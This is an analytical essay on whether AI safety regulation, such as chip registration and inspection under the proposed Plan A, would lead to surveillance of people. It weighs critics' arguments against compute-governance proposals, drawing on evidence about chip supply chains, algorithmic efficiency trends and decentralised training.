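# Does AI regulation lead to surveillance and supply-chain controls? The arguments and the evidence

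## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

AI safety regulation means rules that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Whether such rules lead to surveillance became a public dispute in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended Plan A, a deal under which the United States and China would register and inspect AI chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that house them. Critics called the plan a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who worked on the proposal, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that it resembled the ordinary regulation of eggs, milk and prescription sedatives.

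Critics claim that AI regulation leads to both supply-chain controls and surveillance. Plan A openly asks for supply-chain controls, so the serious dispute is over whether controls on chips would lead to the monitoring of people. Whether regulation is worth having is a separate question. Someone may expect surveillance and still want the rules because they fear a catastrophe more, or expect no surveillance and still object, for instance because Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). Alexander considers that ban a real loss of freedom, but says it has nothing to do with surveillance, since nobody would search computers for the models that already exist.

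### What AI chips are and who makes them

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor that does the arithmetic AI systems need. Developers use large numbers of them to do research, train models and run those models for customers, according to *AI Chip Users*, a data series from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. The best-known example, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000 by Alexander's figure, which is too expensive for a laptop. Analysts measure other chips in "H100-equivalents".

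Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a vast body of data. The usual measure of the work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's figures of July 2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. One H100 chip would need some 28,000 years to do this, and a hundred thousand would need about 102 days. The estimate rests on vague public statements by xAI, but even if it is off by a factor of two or three, the run would still be far too large for a hobbyist. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days.

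Chips exchange results constantly during training, so developers usually put them close together. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined have less.

Few firms can make such chips. The leading American designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the circuits on silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies data to the processor, and TSMC packages the memory and processor together, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists ASML of the Netherlands as the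 only supplier of the lithography machines and puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at 90%.

How far inspection would spill over into other industries depends partly on which part of this chain inspectors monitor. By one Epoch AI estimate, the four American designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, though Epoch's components explorer puts packaging at 80–85%. They took only about 12% of advanced processor production, and much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Counting memory stacks and finished packages would therefore cover little except AI chips, while counting wafers would also mean monitoring the phone industry.

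Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But the owners are often not the users, and most users are not training leading models. An Epoch AI analyst's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million sold. Google and Meta account for a good part of the rest, but a register of every AI chip would still include a great many that are never used to train frontier models.

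### Why regulators reach for chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power, or "compute", is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. A big cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a state can withhold them from a particular buyer. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. Chip production depends on a handful of companies. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control, because anyone who has a copy can make another.

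These advantages are greatest at the factory and shrink as goods move away from it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Regulators who lose track of goods have an obvious reason to ask buyers for more information.

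People who favour regulating compute have been fairly open about the danger. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) calls it "a double-edged sword" that governments could use to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. The first safeguard the paper proposes is to exclude small-scale computing. Supporters and critics of compute regulation therefore largely agree that the danger exists, but disagree about whether the safeguards would hold.

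### Watching goods, organisations and people

"Surveillance" covers quite different things depending on what a government watches.

When a government tracks goods such as chips, it wants to know where each one is and who has it. An international chip registry, one of the mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would record this. Owners might resent it, and a complete list would interest a foreign military, but serial numbers and addresses don't reveal anyone's opinions.

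To monitor organisations, the government registers chipmakers, data centres and AI developers, inspects them, and requires them to report details such as the size of training runs. Banks and drug factories are subject to similar rules. The harms are mostly leaked trade secrets and official leverage over companies. Monitoring between states also creates a risk of espionage. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each party to Plan A would have to trust the other not to use inspections to collect intelligence.

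When applied to people, "surveillance" has its ordinary meaning. An authority learns what a researcher is working on, what a cloud customer is running or what somebody has asked a chatbot, and can act against that person. Constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches apply most clearly to this kind of monitoring. Ramez Naam, a technology writer quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, said that Plan A violates at least the spirit of both protections.

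These categories overlap, most of all in the data centre, where the chips, the company and the customers' data are all in one building. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to identify its buyers, and the buyer of cloud computing may be a corporation or a lone researcher. Heim and colleagues argue that a KYC rule confined to direct purchasers of large amounts of cloud capacity would put almost no privacy burden on consumers. That seems right for the rule as they describe it, but the burden depends on where the threshold for "large" is set and whether it later changes.

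Alexander's own comparison shows how controls on goods can extend to people. Under American controls on drugs such as Xanax, factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection. Pharmacies also enter each sale to a customer in a database that every doctor in the state can open. He concludes that most people who don't make Xanax "weren't affected in any way". That arguably overlooks the patients in the database, but the comparison supports him on scale, because the records cover only people who buy these drugs, not the whole population.

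### Four routes from a rule to surveillance

Alexander separates the direct effects of a rule from the indirect effects of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly deprives people who enjoy the drug, and enforcing the ban led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and sniffer dogs at airports. This distinction is useful but too coarse for testing the critics' claim, which can come true in four ways.

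A rule may require monitoring directly. If a law requires data centres to record their customers' identities, or to show inspectors what runs on the chips, anyone can read its text and see whom it covers.

A rule may also place no requirements on individuals but be impossible to enforce without watching them. The two drug examples differ in this respect. Police search travellers for cocaine because its producers are hidden, whereas Xanax comes from registered factories that inspectors know how to find. Whether AI is more like cocaine or Xanax depends on how few places can carry out the dangerous activity, and on how long that number stays small.

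A system built to comply with the rule, or the data it collects, may also be used for purposes beyond the original one, which is known as function creep. Number plates, for example, identified vehicles for decades before cameras that could read them made it possible to follow drivers. Often no new statute is necessary, because a police force or an intelligence service can ask for a file that already exists. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, raised a similar concern when he wrote that Plan A hands the state "the very structures needed for deep repression and control". The AI Futures Project replied, in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, that the American government can already see into data centres if it chooses, and that Plan A's network taps would let the public and foreign governments see into them too. If that is correct, Plan A gives Washington less new power than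 Krier supposes, but permanently installed equipment might still make its existing power cheaper and more tempting to use.

Finally, the rule may make broader rules easier to pass later. It creates an agency with staff and a budget, fixes definitions, and gets companies used to reporting. Alexander grants a version of this worry, which is that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it. Unlike function creep, this route requires lawmakers or regulators to act again, which gives opponents another chance to stop them.

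| Route | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule orders monitoring | A legal text that requires records of individuals or their activity | A text whose duties stop at chips and companies |
| Enforcement needs monitoring | Evasion defeats the narrow rule, and officials turn to watching individuals | A narrow rule that works for years without such powers |
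| Data find a new use | Documented requests, transfers or court cases outside the original purpose | Independent audits, over years, that find no such use |
| Wider rules follow | Lawmakers extend the rule, or build on its agency and definitions, to cover more people | A rule that keeps its scope or lapses, despite attempts to widen it |

An absence of evidence counts for more in some rows than in others. If a statute contains no duty to monitor individuals, that is nearly conclusive evidence that it doesn't order such monitoring. A lack of reported misuse of collected data is much weaker evidence that no misuse occurred, since the agencies best placed to misuse the data are also the least likely to disclose it.

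### The attribution problem

A measure that follows an AI law may have another cause. Alexander writes that the Trump administration adopted its January 2026 chip rules as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. By his account, the rules required chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers, certify the physical security of the chips' eventual users, and submit chips to outside laboratories for performance tests. A reader who saw only these requirements could easily mistake them for an AI safety regime.

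His other example concerns monitoring people. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the activity did not meet the threshold for doing so. Canada's AI minister then summoned executives to discuss when they should report users to the police. This kind of monitoring is highly personal, but the pressure for more of it came from a violent crime, so it does not count as a consequence of AI safety regulation.

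Defenders cannot dismiss every awkward case this way, however. Heim and colleagues define compute governance broadly enough to include misuse risks, support for domestic industry and geopolitical competition. They discuss export controls alongside President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which introduced reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If advocates regard these as one set of tools, critics may fairly ask whether customer checks created for a trade rule would carry over to a safety rule, since a government's original reason for creating them gives little indication of who will use them later.

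A better test is whether the measure would exist without the AI safety rule. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether officials proposed the measure before the safety rule, what reason they gave, and whether the measure relies on the rule's legal powers or on data collected under it. They can also check whether countries without such a rule adopted the same measure at about the same time. If they did, the safety rule is probably not the main cause. If only places with the rule adopted the measure, and officials there relied on the rule to do so, the critics have a much stronger case.

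## Why do critics expect AI safety rules to require surveillance?

The argument is older than Plan A. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher, made it in full in a November 2023 blog post, *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*. He regards the threat of human extinction from AI as imaginary, but argues that if it were real, a government would have to monitor what people compute on their own laptops and phones.

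### From many methods to every laptop

Togelius starts with nuclear weapons, the usual example of a dangerous technology that treaties have contained. A bomb requires uranium, which occurs only in certain places, and centrifuges that a few manufacturers make only to enrich it. The work costs billions of dollars and involves thousands of people, so it is fairly easy to notice. Strict control also deprives the public of little, because nobody needs a reactor at home when large plants can supply the grid.

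He thinks AI differs on all of these points, and reasons as follows:

1. AI is a loose collection of methods. Today's leading systems mostly use gradient descent, which improves a model through a long series of small corrections. Symbolic planning and other approaches once looked like the future too, and nobody knows which method will produce the next advance.
2. Any of these methods can in principle run on an ordinary computer, or on many ordinary computers linked together, and billions of those exist.
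3. If a government restricts one method, researchers will get the same capability from another. Planning software can use tree search, constraint satisfaction or evolutionary algorithms. Recurrent neural networks can perform about as well as transformers, the design behind current chatbots.
4. An effective rule must therefore cover computing in general, under a definition that officials keep revising, and some authority must be able to check what people run on their own devices.

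The third premise is a serious problem for the rule Togelius had in mind, a limit on a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A developer could split one large model into several small ones that exchange messages, or move information out of the model and into a database. A limit on computation is harder to avoid in this way. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who proposes such a limit in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), notes that it applies more or less regardless of how developers write their software. Replacing a transformer with a recurrent network doesn't help a developer avoid the limit if both need 10^27 operations. The developer would need a method that uses far less computation, and Togelius's examples of substitution don't show that one is always available.

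The second premise depends heavily on the words "in principle". A laptop can do every calculation in a frontier training run, but it would take longer than a human lifetime. Linking distant machines helps less than it might, because they have to exchange results constantly during training. According to Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used data-centre chips in different places. Nobody could train a frontier model on consumer devices in secret, because it would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to an estimate from Plan A that Alexander cites.

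So the conclusion doesn't follow for rules that cover only today's largest models. It is much more plausible for rules on dangerous capabilities that need little computing power, and supporters of regulation accept that these capabilities may exist. Sastry and colleagues mention AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics processor. They write that limits on computing power cannot reliably reach hardware on this scale, so governments would need other policies. Togelius would expect the monitoring of individuals to begin with those policies.

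He proposes banning regulation of large models and treating computing as part of free speech. Governments could still regulate products according to their purpose, such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis.

### Who would control the models

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, an organisation that teaches and researches AI, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing their development. Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a pen or a computer, incapable of harm, so the only way to prevent misuse of a general-purpose AI model is to withhold the model itself and offer the public a restricted service like ChatGPT.

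People inside the licensed companies would still have the full model, and Howard thinks this difference in power could not last. Rivals would try to steal the model, bribe someone for it, or train their own, which he estimated would cost about $100 million. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies or in the government departments that decide who gets access.

Howard argues that stopping these rivals would require surveillance. He believes that limits on computing power would fail because volunteers could pool their gaming hardware, as they did for the scientific project Folding@Home. He quotes Yo Shavit, a researcher who studied how chips could help verify training runs. Shavit wrote that exhaustive enforcement through hardware would mean policing individuals' personal computers, which he called ethically unacceptable. Howard answers that control wouldn't work without such policing.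 Both men agree on what complete enforcement would require, so the remaining question is whether incomplete enforcement is worth having. Judging by the evidence on decentralised training, it would still cover every frontier developer, which is much more than Howard allows.

Brian Chau responded to the same white paper in From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*. The essay is milder than its title. Chau grants that rules for AI and hardware companies at least leave out normal users. He thinks attempts to regulate what AI systems write are far worse, because nobody can tell that writing apart from what people write. But he fears the white paper's approach would lead to regulators controlling the companies and using them to censor or attack individuals, as he believes happened with social media.

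This seems a more likely path to surveillance than the one Togelius describes, at least for AI that people use through a website. The company already holds the conversations, so the government wouldn't need access to anyone's laptop. But officials can pressure a company under many kinds of law, so the danger is not limited to safety regulation.

Chau's comparison is also awkward for Togelius and Howard, who both want governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development. An inspector can audit a bank or hospital that uses AI. But when someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, enforcement requires a person or program to read what they typed, which inspecting a training run does not.

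Other critics worry more about the people who would run the system. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts that governments have good enough incentives. In the discussion below the essay, he argued that firms often account for distant costs better than politicians do. A retiring farmer who exhausts the soil lowers the sale price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no comparable asset to protect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, replied that supporters of regulation know how often it fails but think having none would be worse. He wanted targeted rules, especially one requiring developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do.

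Some people who take the risk from AI seriously share the critics' worry. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote that the measures the most pessimistic advocates consider sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves. They might lead to totalitarianism, or governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo recalled saying that the most likely outcome was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

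The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, with Lazar and Howard, argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation" policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI. They consider these policies infeasible to enforce, and harmful because a society that relies on a few providers has single points of failure. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse. If they are right that some people would get around the limits, a government could tolerate this or tighten enforcement, and only tighter enforcement leads towards surveillance.

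Sastry and colleagues take much of this seriously, even though they see a large role for computing power in governing AI. They cite Howard in their own list of risks. Reports from cloud providers could reveal sensitive information about customers, and a central store of these reports would attract spies and thieves. Attackers might take over a remote off-switch built into chips. Companies might try to use the state's new authority for their own ends. Sastry and colleagues also mention the suppression of dissent among the historical results of centralised power.

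### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Critics often cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show where safety arguments lead. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back.

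Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Keeping the discovery secret would fail because other physicists would make it too. Closing physics departments would also fail, since some of the expelled students would work out the reason. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might confiscate glass and batteries after explosions had destroyed a few cities. To find what people had hidden, they would use paid informers, frequent home raids and continuous digital monitoring.

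The vulnerable world hypothesis is a general version of this story. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law.
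- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

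Some inventions might let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. Bostrom writes that to be generally able to deal with such inventions, the world would need ubiquitous, real-time surveillance, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention exists. As an illustration, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear. It would transmit encrypted audio and video to a system that monitors for signs of forbidden behaviour. A press account, *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, reports his calculation that tags at $140 each would cost less than 1% of world output.

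Bostrom doesn't recommend that anyone build this system now. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A reader defending him in the discussion of Tabarrok's earlier essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) quoted a passage in which he says that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many kinds of vulnerability. Bostrom still counts this as a considerable reason to bring them about, and says its strength depends roughly on how probable the hypothesis is.

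An early reader, in a forum discussion of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, predicted that people would report Bostrom's freedom tag as a policy recommendation. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, came close to doing so when he announced a draft chapter as a response to Bostrom's "calls" for global surveillance of AI and robotics research. In the published study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer acknowledges that Bostrom admits the dangers but says Bostrom suggests the sacrifice is worthwhile, without mentioning the condition on which Bostrom's argument rests.

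Thierer's practical objections remain valid whatever Bostrom meant. He asks who would fund and run a worldwide monitoring system, and doubts that the United Nations could persuade every government to open its laboratories. Beneficial and harmful uses rest on largely the same science, so inspectors would have to monitor all of the research in real time, and scientists who feared losing trade secrets might abandon useful work. Thierer also quotes Tabarrok's remark that global totalitarianism is itself an existential risk.

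His evidence that AI would require such a system is weaker. He relies on a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware, and that article is a poor guide to frontier training today. He also accepts that strict rules may be necessary for lethal autonomous weapons and for pervasive police use of facial recognition. Restricting police use of facial recognition would reduce surveillance.

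Supporters of chip controls can draw the opposite lesson from the nuclear story. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, so governments could limit their spread without searching every home for glass and batteries. Aguirre says that large amounts of computing power are similarly scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Togelius agrees about nuclear weapons but thinks the ingredients of AI are everywhere. They disagree about how much hardware a dangerous system needs, which engineers can measure, at least for existing systems.

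### Regulating a handful of companies

Aguirre anticipates the charge that a worldwide limit would require "privacy-shattering surveillance" and says it would require only the cooperation of a handful of large companies. He proposes capping the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 operations and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 operations per second. Security features in the chips would help enforce both caps. Overseers could measure only usage, with no direct access to data or models, and outsiders could inspect the monitoring software to confirm that it recorded nothing else.

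He acknowledges that this could change. As chips get faster, a fixed limit would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to a single graphics processor. Better algorithms might also force governments to lower the limit. He adds in a note that, within one country, the scheme would look a lot like nationalising computation. These concessions bring him closer to Togelius than his opening claim suggests. If nobody raised the limit, the rule could spread from companies to hobbyists without legislators voting to extend it.

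Alexander uses the controls on Xanax to answer the more general fear that regulating an industry leads to an oppressive state. He argues that chip factories should be even easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. He admits that the controls are extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who fill in more forms, miss prescriptions when something goes wrong and sometimes face severe shortages. He doesn't examine whether the monitoring of patients has stayed within its original purpose.

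Alexander estimates that rules like Plan A's would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying it is to work in. The estimate is rough. In a footnote, he gives his own guess as 40th to 75th, a chip expert's as 20th to 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's as 60th to 97th. The ranking also has little to do with surveillance, because it measures the burden on companies. Banks have a great deal of paperwork, and Alexander remarks that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich, but a chipmaker could face just as much paperwork and know nothing about the people who eventually use its chips.

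Alexander expects Plan A to end new open-weight models and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, and he concedes that it could also lead to controls on consumer hardware. If an AI-driven boom put production of consumer chips on track to reach about twice its current level, Plan A suggests either a cap-and-trade system, under which manufacturers would need tradable permits, or redesigning consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. Without such a boom, Alexander expects production to reach that level only in the mid-2030s. He describes the cap-and-trade system as a temporary tax and says that nobody would need a licence for a laptop.

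Readers of Astral Codex Ten questioned the redesign. One, who builds home computers from old server parts, didn't want hardware that controls what its owner may run. Others asked how a chip could do graphics but not AI, since both consist largely of the same kind of arithmetic. The answer matters for privacy, because a chip that detects and blocks training runs has to examine what its owner is doing, even if it never reports it to anyone, while a chip that is just slow at the calculations used in AI training reveals nothing about its owner. Alexander doesn't say which design he has in mind.

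Another reader expected a cycle in which manufacturers would design a chip just below the legal threshold, developers would buy it in bulk, and regulators would respond with a much broader definition. Others answered that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time and that regulators could leave a margin of safety. A margin would delay the cycle, but manufacturers would still have an incentive to design chips just below the threshold.

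Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails against this kind of expansion. First, they would exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule confined to them would leave almost all computing alone. Second, they would use technology that protects privacy, ideally so that a regulator would learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. They would also reserve these controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, review the thresholds at least once a year, and write safeguards into law where possible, including limits on the information that regulators can demand.

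These precautions are sensible, but the first and fourth can conflict. An annual review can widen a rule as easily as narrow it, and the paper says that controls may prove too loose. It also warns that AI hardware and consumer hardware may become harder to separate, in which case governments may have to rely more on tools other than control of computing power.

### Which rules does the argument apply to?

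Togelius's conclusion is about "effective" regulation, and what counts as effective depends on the rule's goal. A speed limit can be effective even if some drivers break it, but a ban on a weapon that can kill millions fails the first time someone evades it and uses the weapon. AI rules range between these cases, and his premises matter much more for those closer to the weapon ban.

| Type of rule | What happens if someone builds a comparable system at home | Resulting pressure to monitor personal computers |
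|---|---|---|
| Standards for products, such as a bank's credit-scoring system | The bank must still comply | None |
| Testing and reporting by developers of the largest models | The rule misses that person but still covers the leading companies | Low while the largest models are the most dangerous |
| A limit on frontier training for a period of years | The limit loses some of its effect | Rises the longer the limit lasts |
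| A permanent worldwide ban on a capability | The ban has failed | High once home computers are powerful enough |

The premise that AI methods vary has the widest reach, because that variety complicates almost any rule that defines AI by its technique. Lawmakers therefore have to choose their definitions carefully and revise them periodically, which is inconvenient but doesn't require surveillance. The conclusion that the government must monitor personal computers depends on two further assumptions: that ordinary machines can produce the dangerous capability, and that the government cannot tolerate even a few people having it. Both assumptions hold in Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, but neither applies to a law that requires the largest developers to test their models and report the results.

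Plan A and Aguirre's proposal belong mainly in the third row. Plan A gradually raises its ceiling on AI capabilities, so a model above the limit one year may be legal a few years later. If the ceiling rises faster than what home computers can do, regulators never have a reason to inspect them. Aguirre expects his caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade and defends them mainly as a way to gain time. He also wants to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but leaves open what people may later choose to allow. An indefinite prohibition would belong in the last row.

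How widely regulators need to monitor therefore depends largely on whether the danger comes from having the best model or from having any model above a certain level. Sastry and colleagues observe that a given capability takes less computing over time, while a frontier model has kept taking more. If the worst risks come from whichever system is most advanced, regulators can focus on a few companies and let older capabilities spread. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, a computing threshold that covers dangerous models today will eventually be too high to cover them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, already allowed for this by setting the reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million.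 At that rate, 10^23 operations would cost roughly $100,000, which some university laboratories could afford.

Even then, a government wouldn't necessarily have to monitor computers. Howard suggests securing the equipment needed to cause harm. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, he writes, protecting all such printers would be a big job but much less invasive than restricting the world's computers. Bostrom proposes a similar partial safeguard, in which a small number of closely monitored providers would offer DNA synthesis as a service. That system would keep records on people who order DNA, a much smaller group than computer owners. Cyberattacks have no equivalent bottleneck, because the attacker needs only a computer and a connection. For such dangers, the critics' prediction depends largely on how soon training a capable enough model becomes cheap.

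## How long could controls stay confined to large data centres?

Training the most advanced AI models will probably still take large data centres at the end of this decade. But matching one of today's advanced models will take much less computing power than it does now, because the amount needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Two trends lower the cost. Chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, puts the resulting fall in price at 30% a year. Developers also find better training methods and better data, so a given level of ability takes fewer operations to reach. If a training run costs C today and software becomes *a* times more efficient each year, the cost after *t* years is C × (0.7/*a*)^*t*. For a run that costs $100 million today, this gives:

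| Yearly gain in software efficiency (*a*) | Cost after five years | Years until the run costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | $17 million | 19 |
| 2 | $525,000 | 6.6 |
| 3 | $69,000 | 4.7 |
| 6 | $2,200 | 3.2 |
| 10 | $170 | 2.6 |

The $170 figure is an illustration, not a forecast of what training such a model will cost. It assumes that both trends stay constant, and it covers only computation, not engineers, data or failed experiments.

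If hardware prices fell by 20% or 40% a year instead of 30%, the five-year costs would change by a factor of about two. Raising *a* from 3 to 6 would divide them by 32, so most of the disagreement about timing comes from different values of *a*. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* still warns against extending any single hardware trend, because several chip designs are now advancing in parallel and each has its own bottlenecks.

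### How fast does software improve?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the standard estimate, which is that the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. The estimate starts from a formula in which a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. It then adds a multiplier that rises exponentially with the calendar year, so that a recent model counts as if it were larger and trained on more data than an older one of the same size.

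Later estimates are mostly higher, and all of them are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects them:

- Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure of 3× has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64×, recalculated with newer data.
- Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also arrive at 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×.
- A second paper by Ho and colleagues (2025) gives 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method.

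The author guesses 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×, but acknowledges that this guess could change from day to day.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in a weighted average that relies on the author's judgement. Taking other studies into account, the author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

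MIRI's measure is close to what matters for controls, because it tracks the resources needed to match what another developer has already done. But it relies on few models and on test scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests. Epoch AI points out a different weakness in one of its author's own papers, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

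Some lower estimates agree with one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, gives three: a halving of the required computation every eight months, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3× that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the prices of open models. Epoch AI calculates a similar gain of 2× to 5× a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same amount of computation to train but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

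A government planning controls could reasonably assume a figure between 3× and 10×. By the simple formula, a well-funded university laboratory could then afford a capability that costs $100 million today within roughly three to five years.

### Why the formula may be too fast for small developers

Many software improvements help large training runs more than small ones. The clearest evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3×10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times more efficient.

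If this pattern holds, someone with a small budget benefits from only part of the progress measured in the published estimates. The formula would also overstate how far costs fall, because each reduction moves the training run to a smaller scale, where the next improvement of this kind is worth less. But the largest of these experiments used only 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The researchers also didn't test improvements in data, which may account for much of the recent progress.

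Efficiency gains from better data can depend on larger models. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the original BERT model for 3% of the computation. Estimates of efficiency usually count only the small model's training, even though the large model had to be trained first. A government that limited frontier training would therefore also slow some of the progress in small models, at least for abilities that no existing model has.

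A breakthrough could still upset the trend. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A commenter on Zvi's post similarly said that sudden improvements that work far below frontier scale have been rare. This is a fair reason to think such a breakthrough is unlikely in any one year, but it is much less reassuring for a ban meant to last decades.

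### Training over the internet

A developer who can't use a large data centre might link many smaller machines. The main obstacle is that the chips must communicate constantly, with several updates a second according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years with ordinary home upload speeds and no special techniques.

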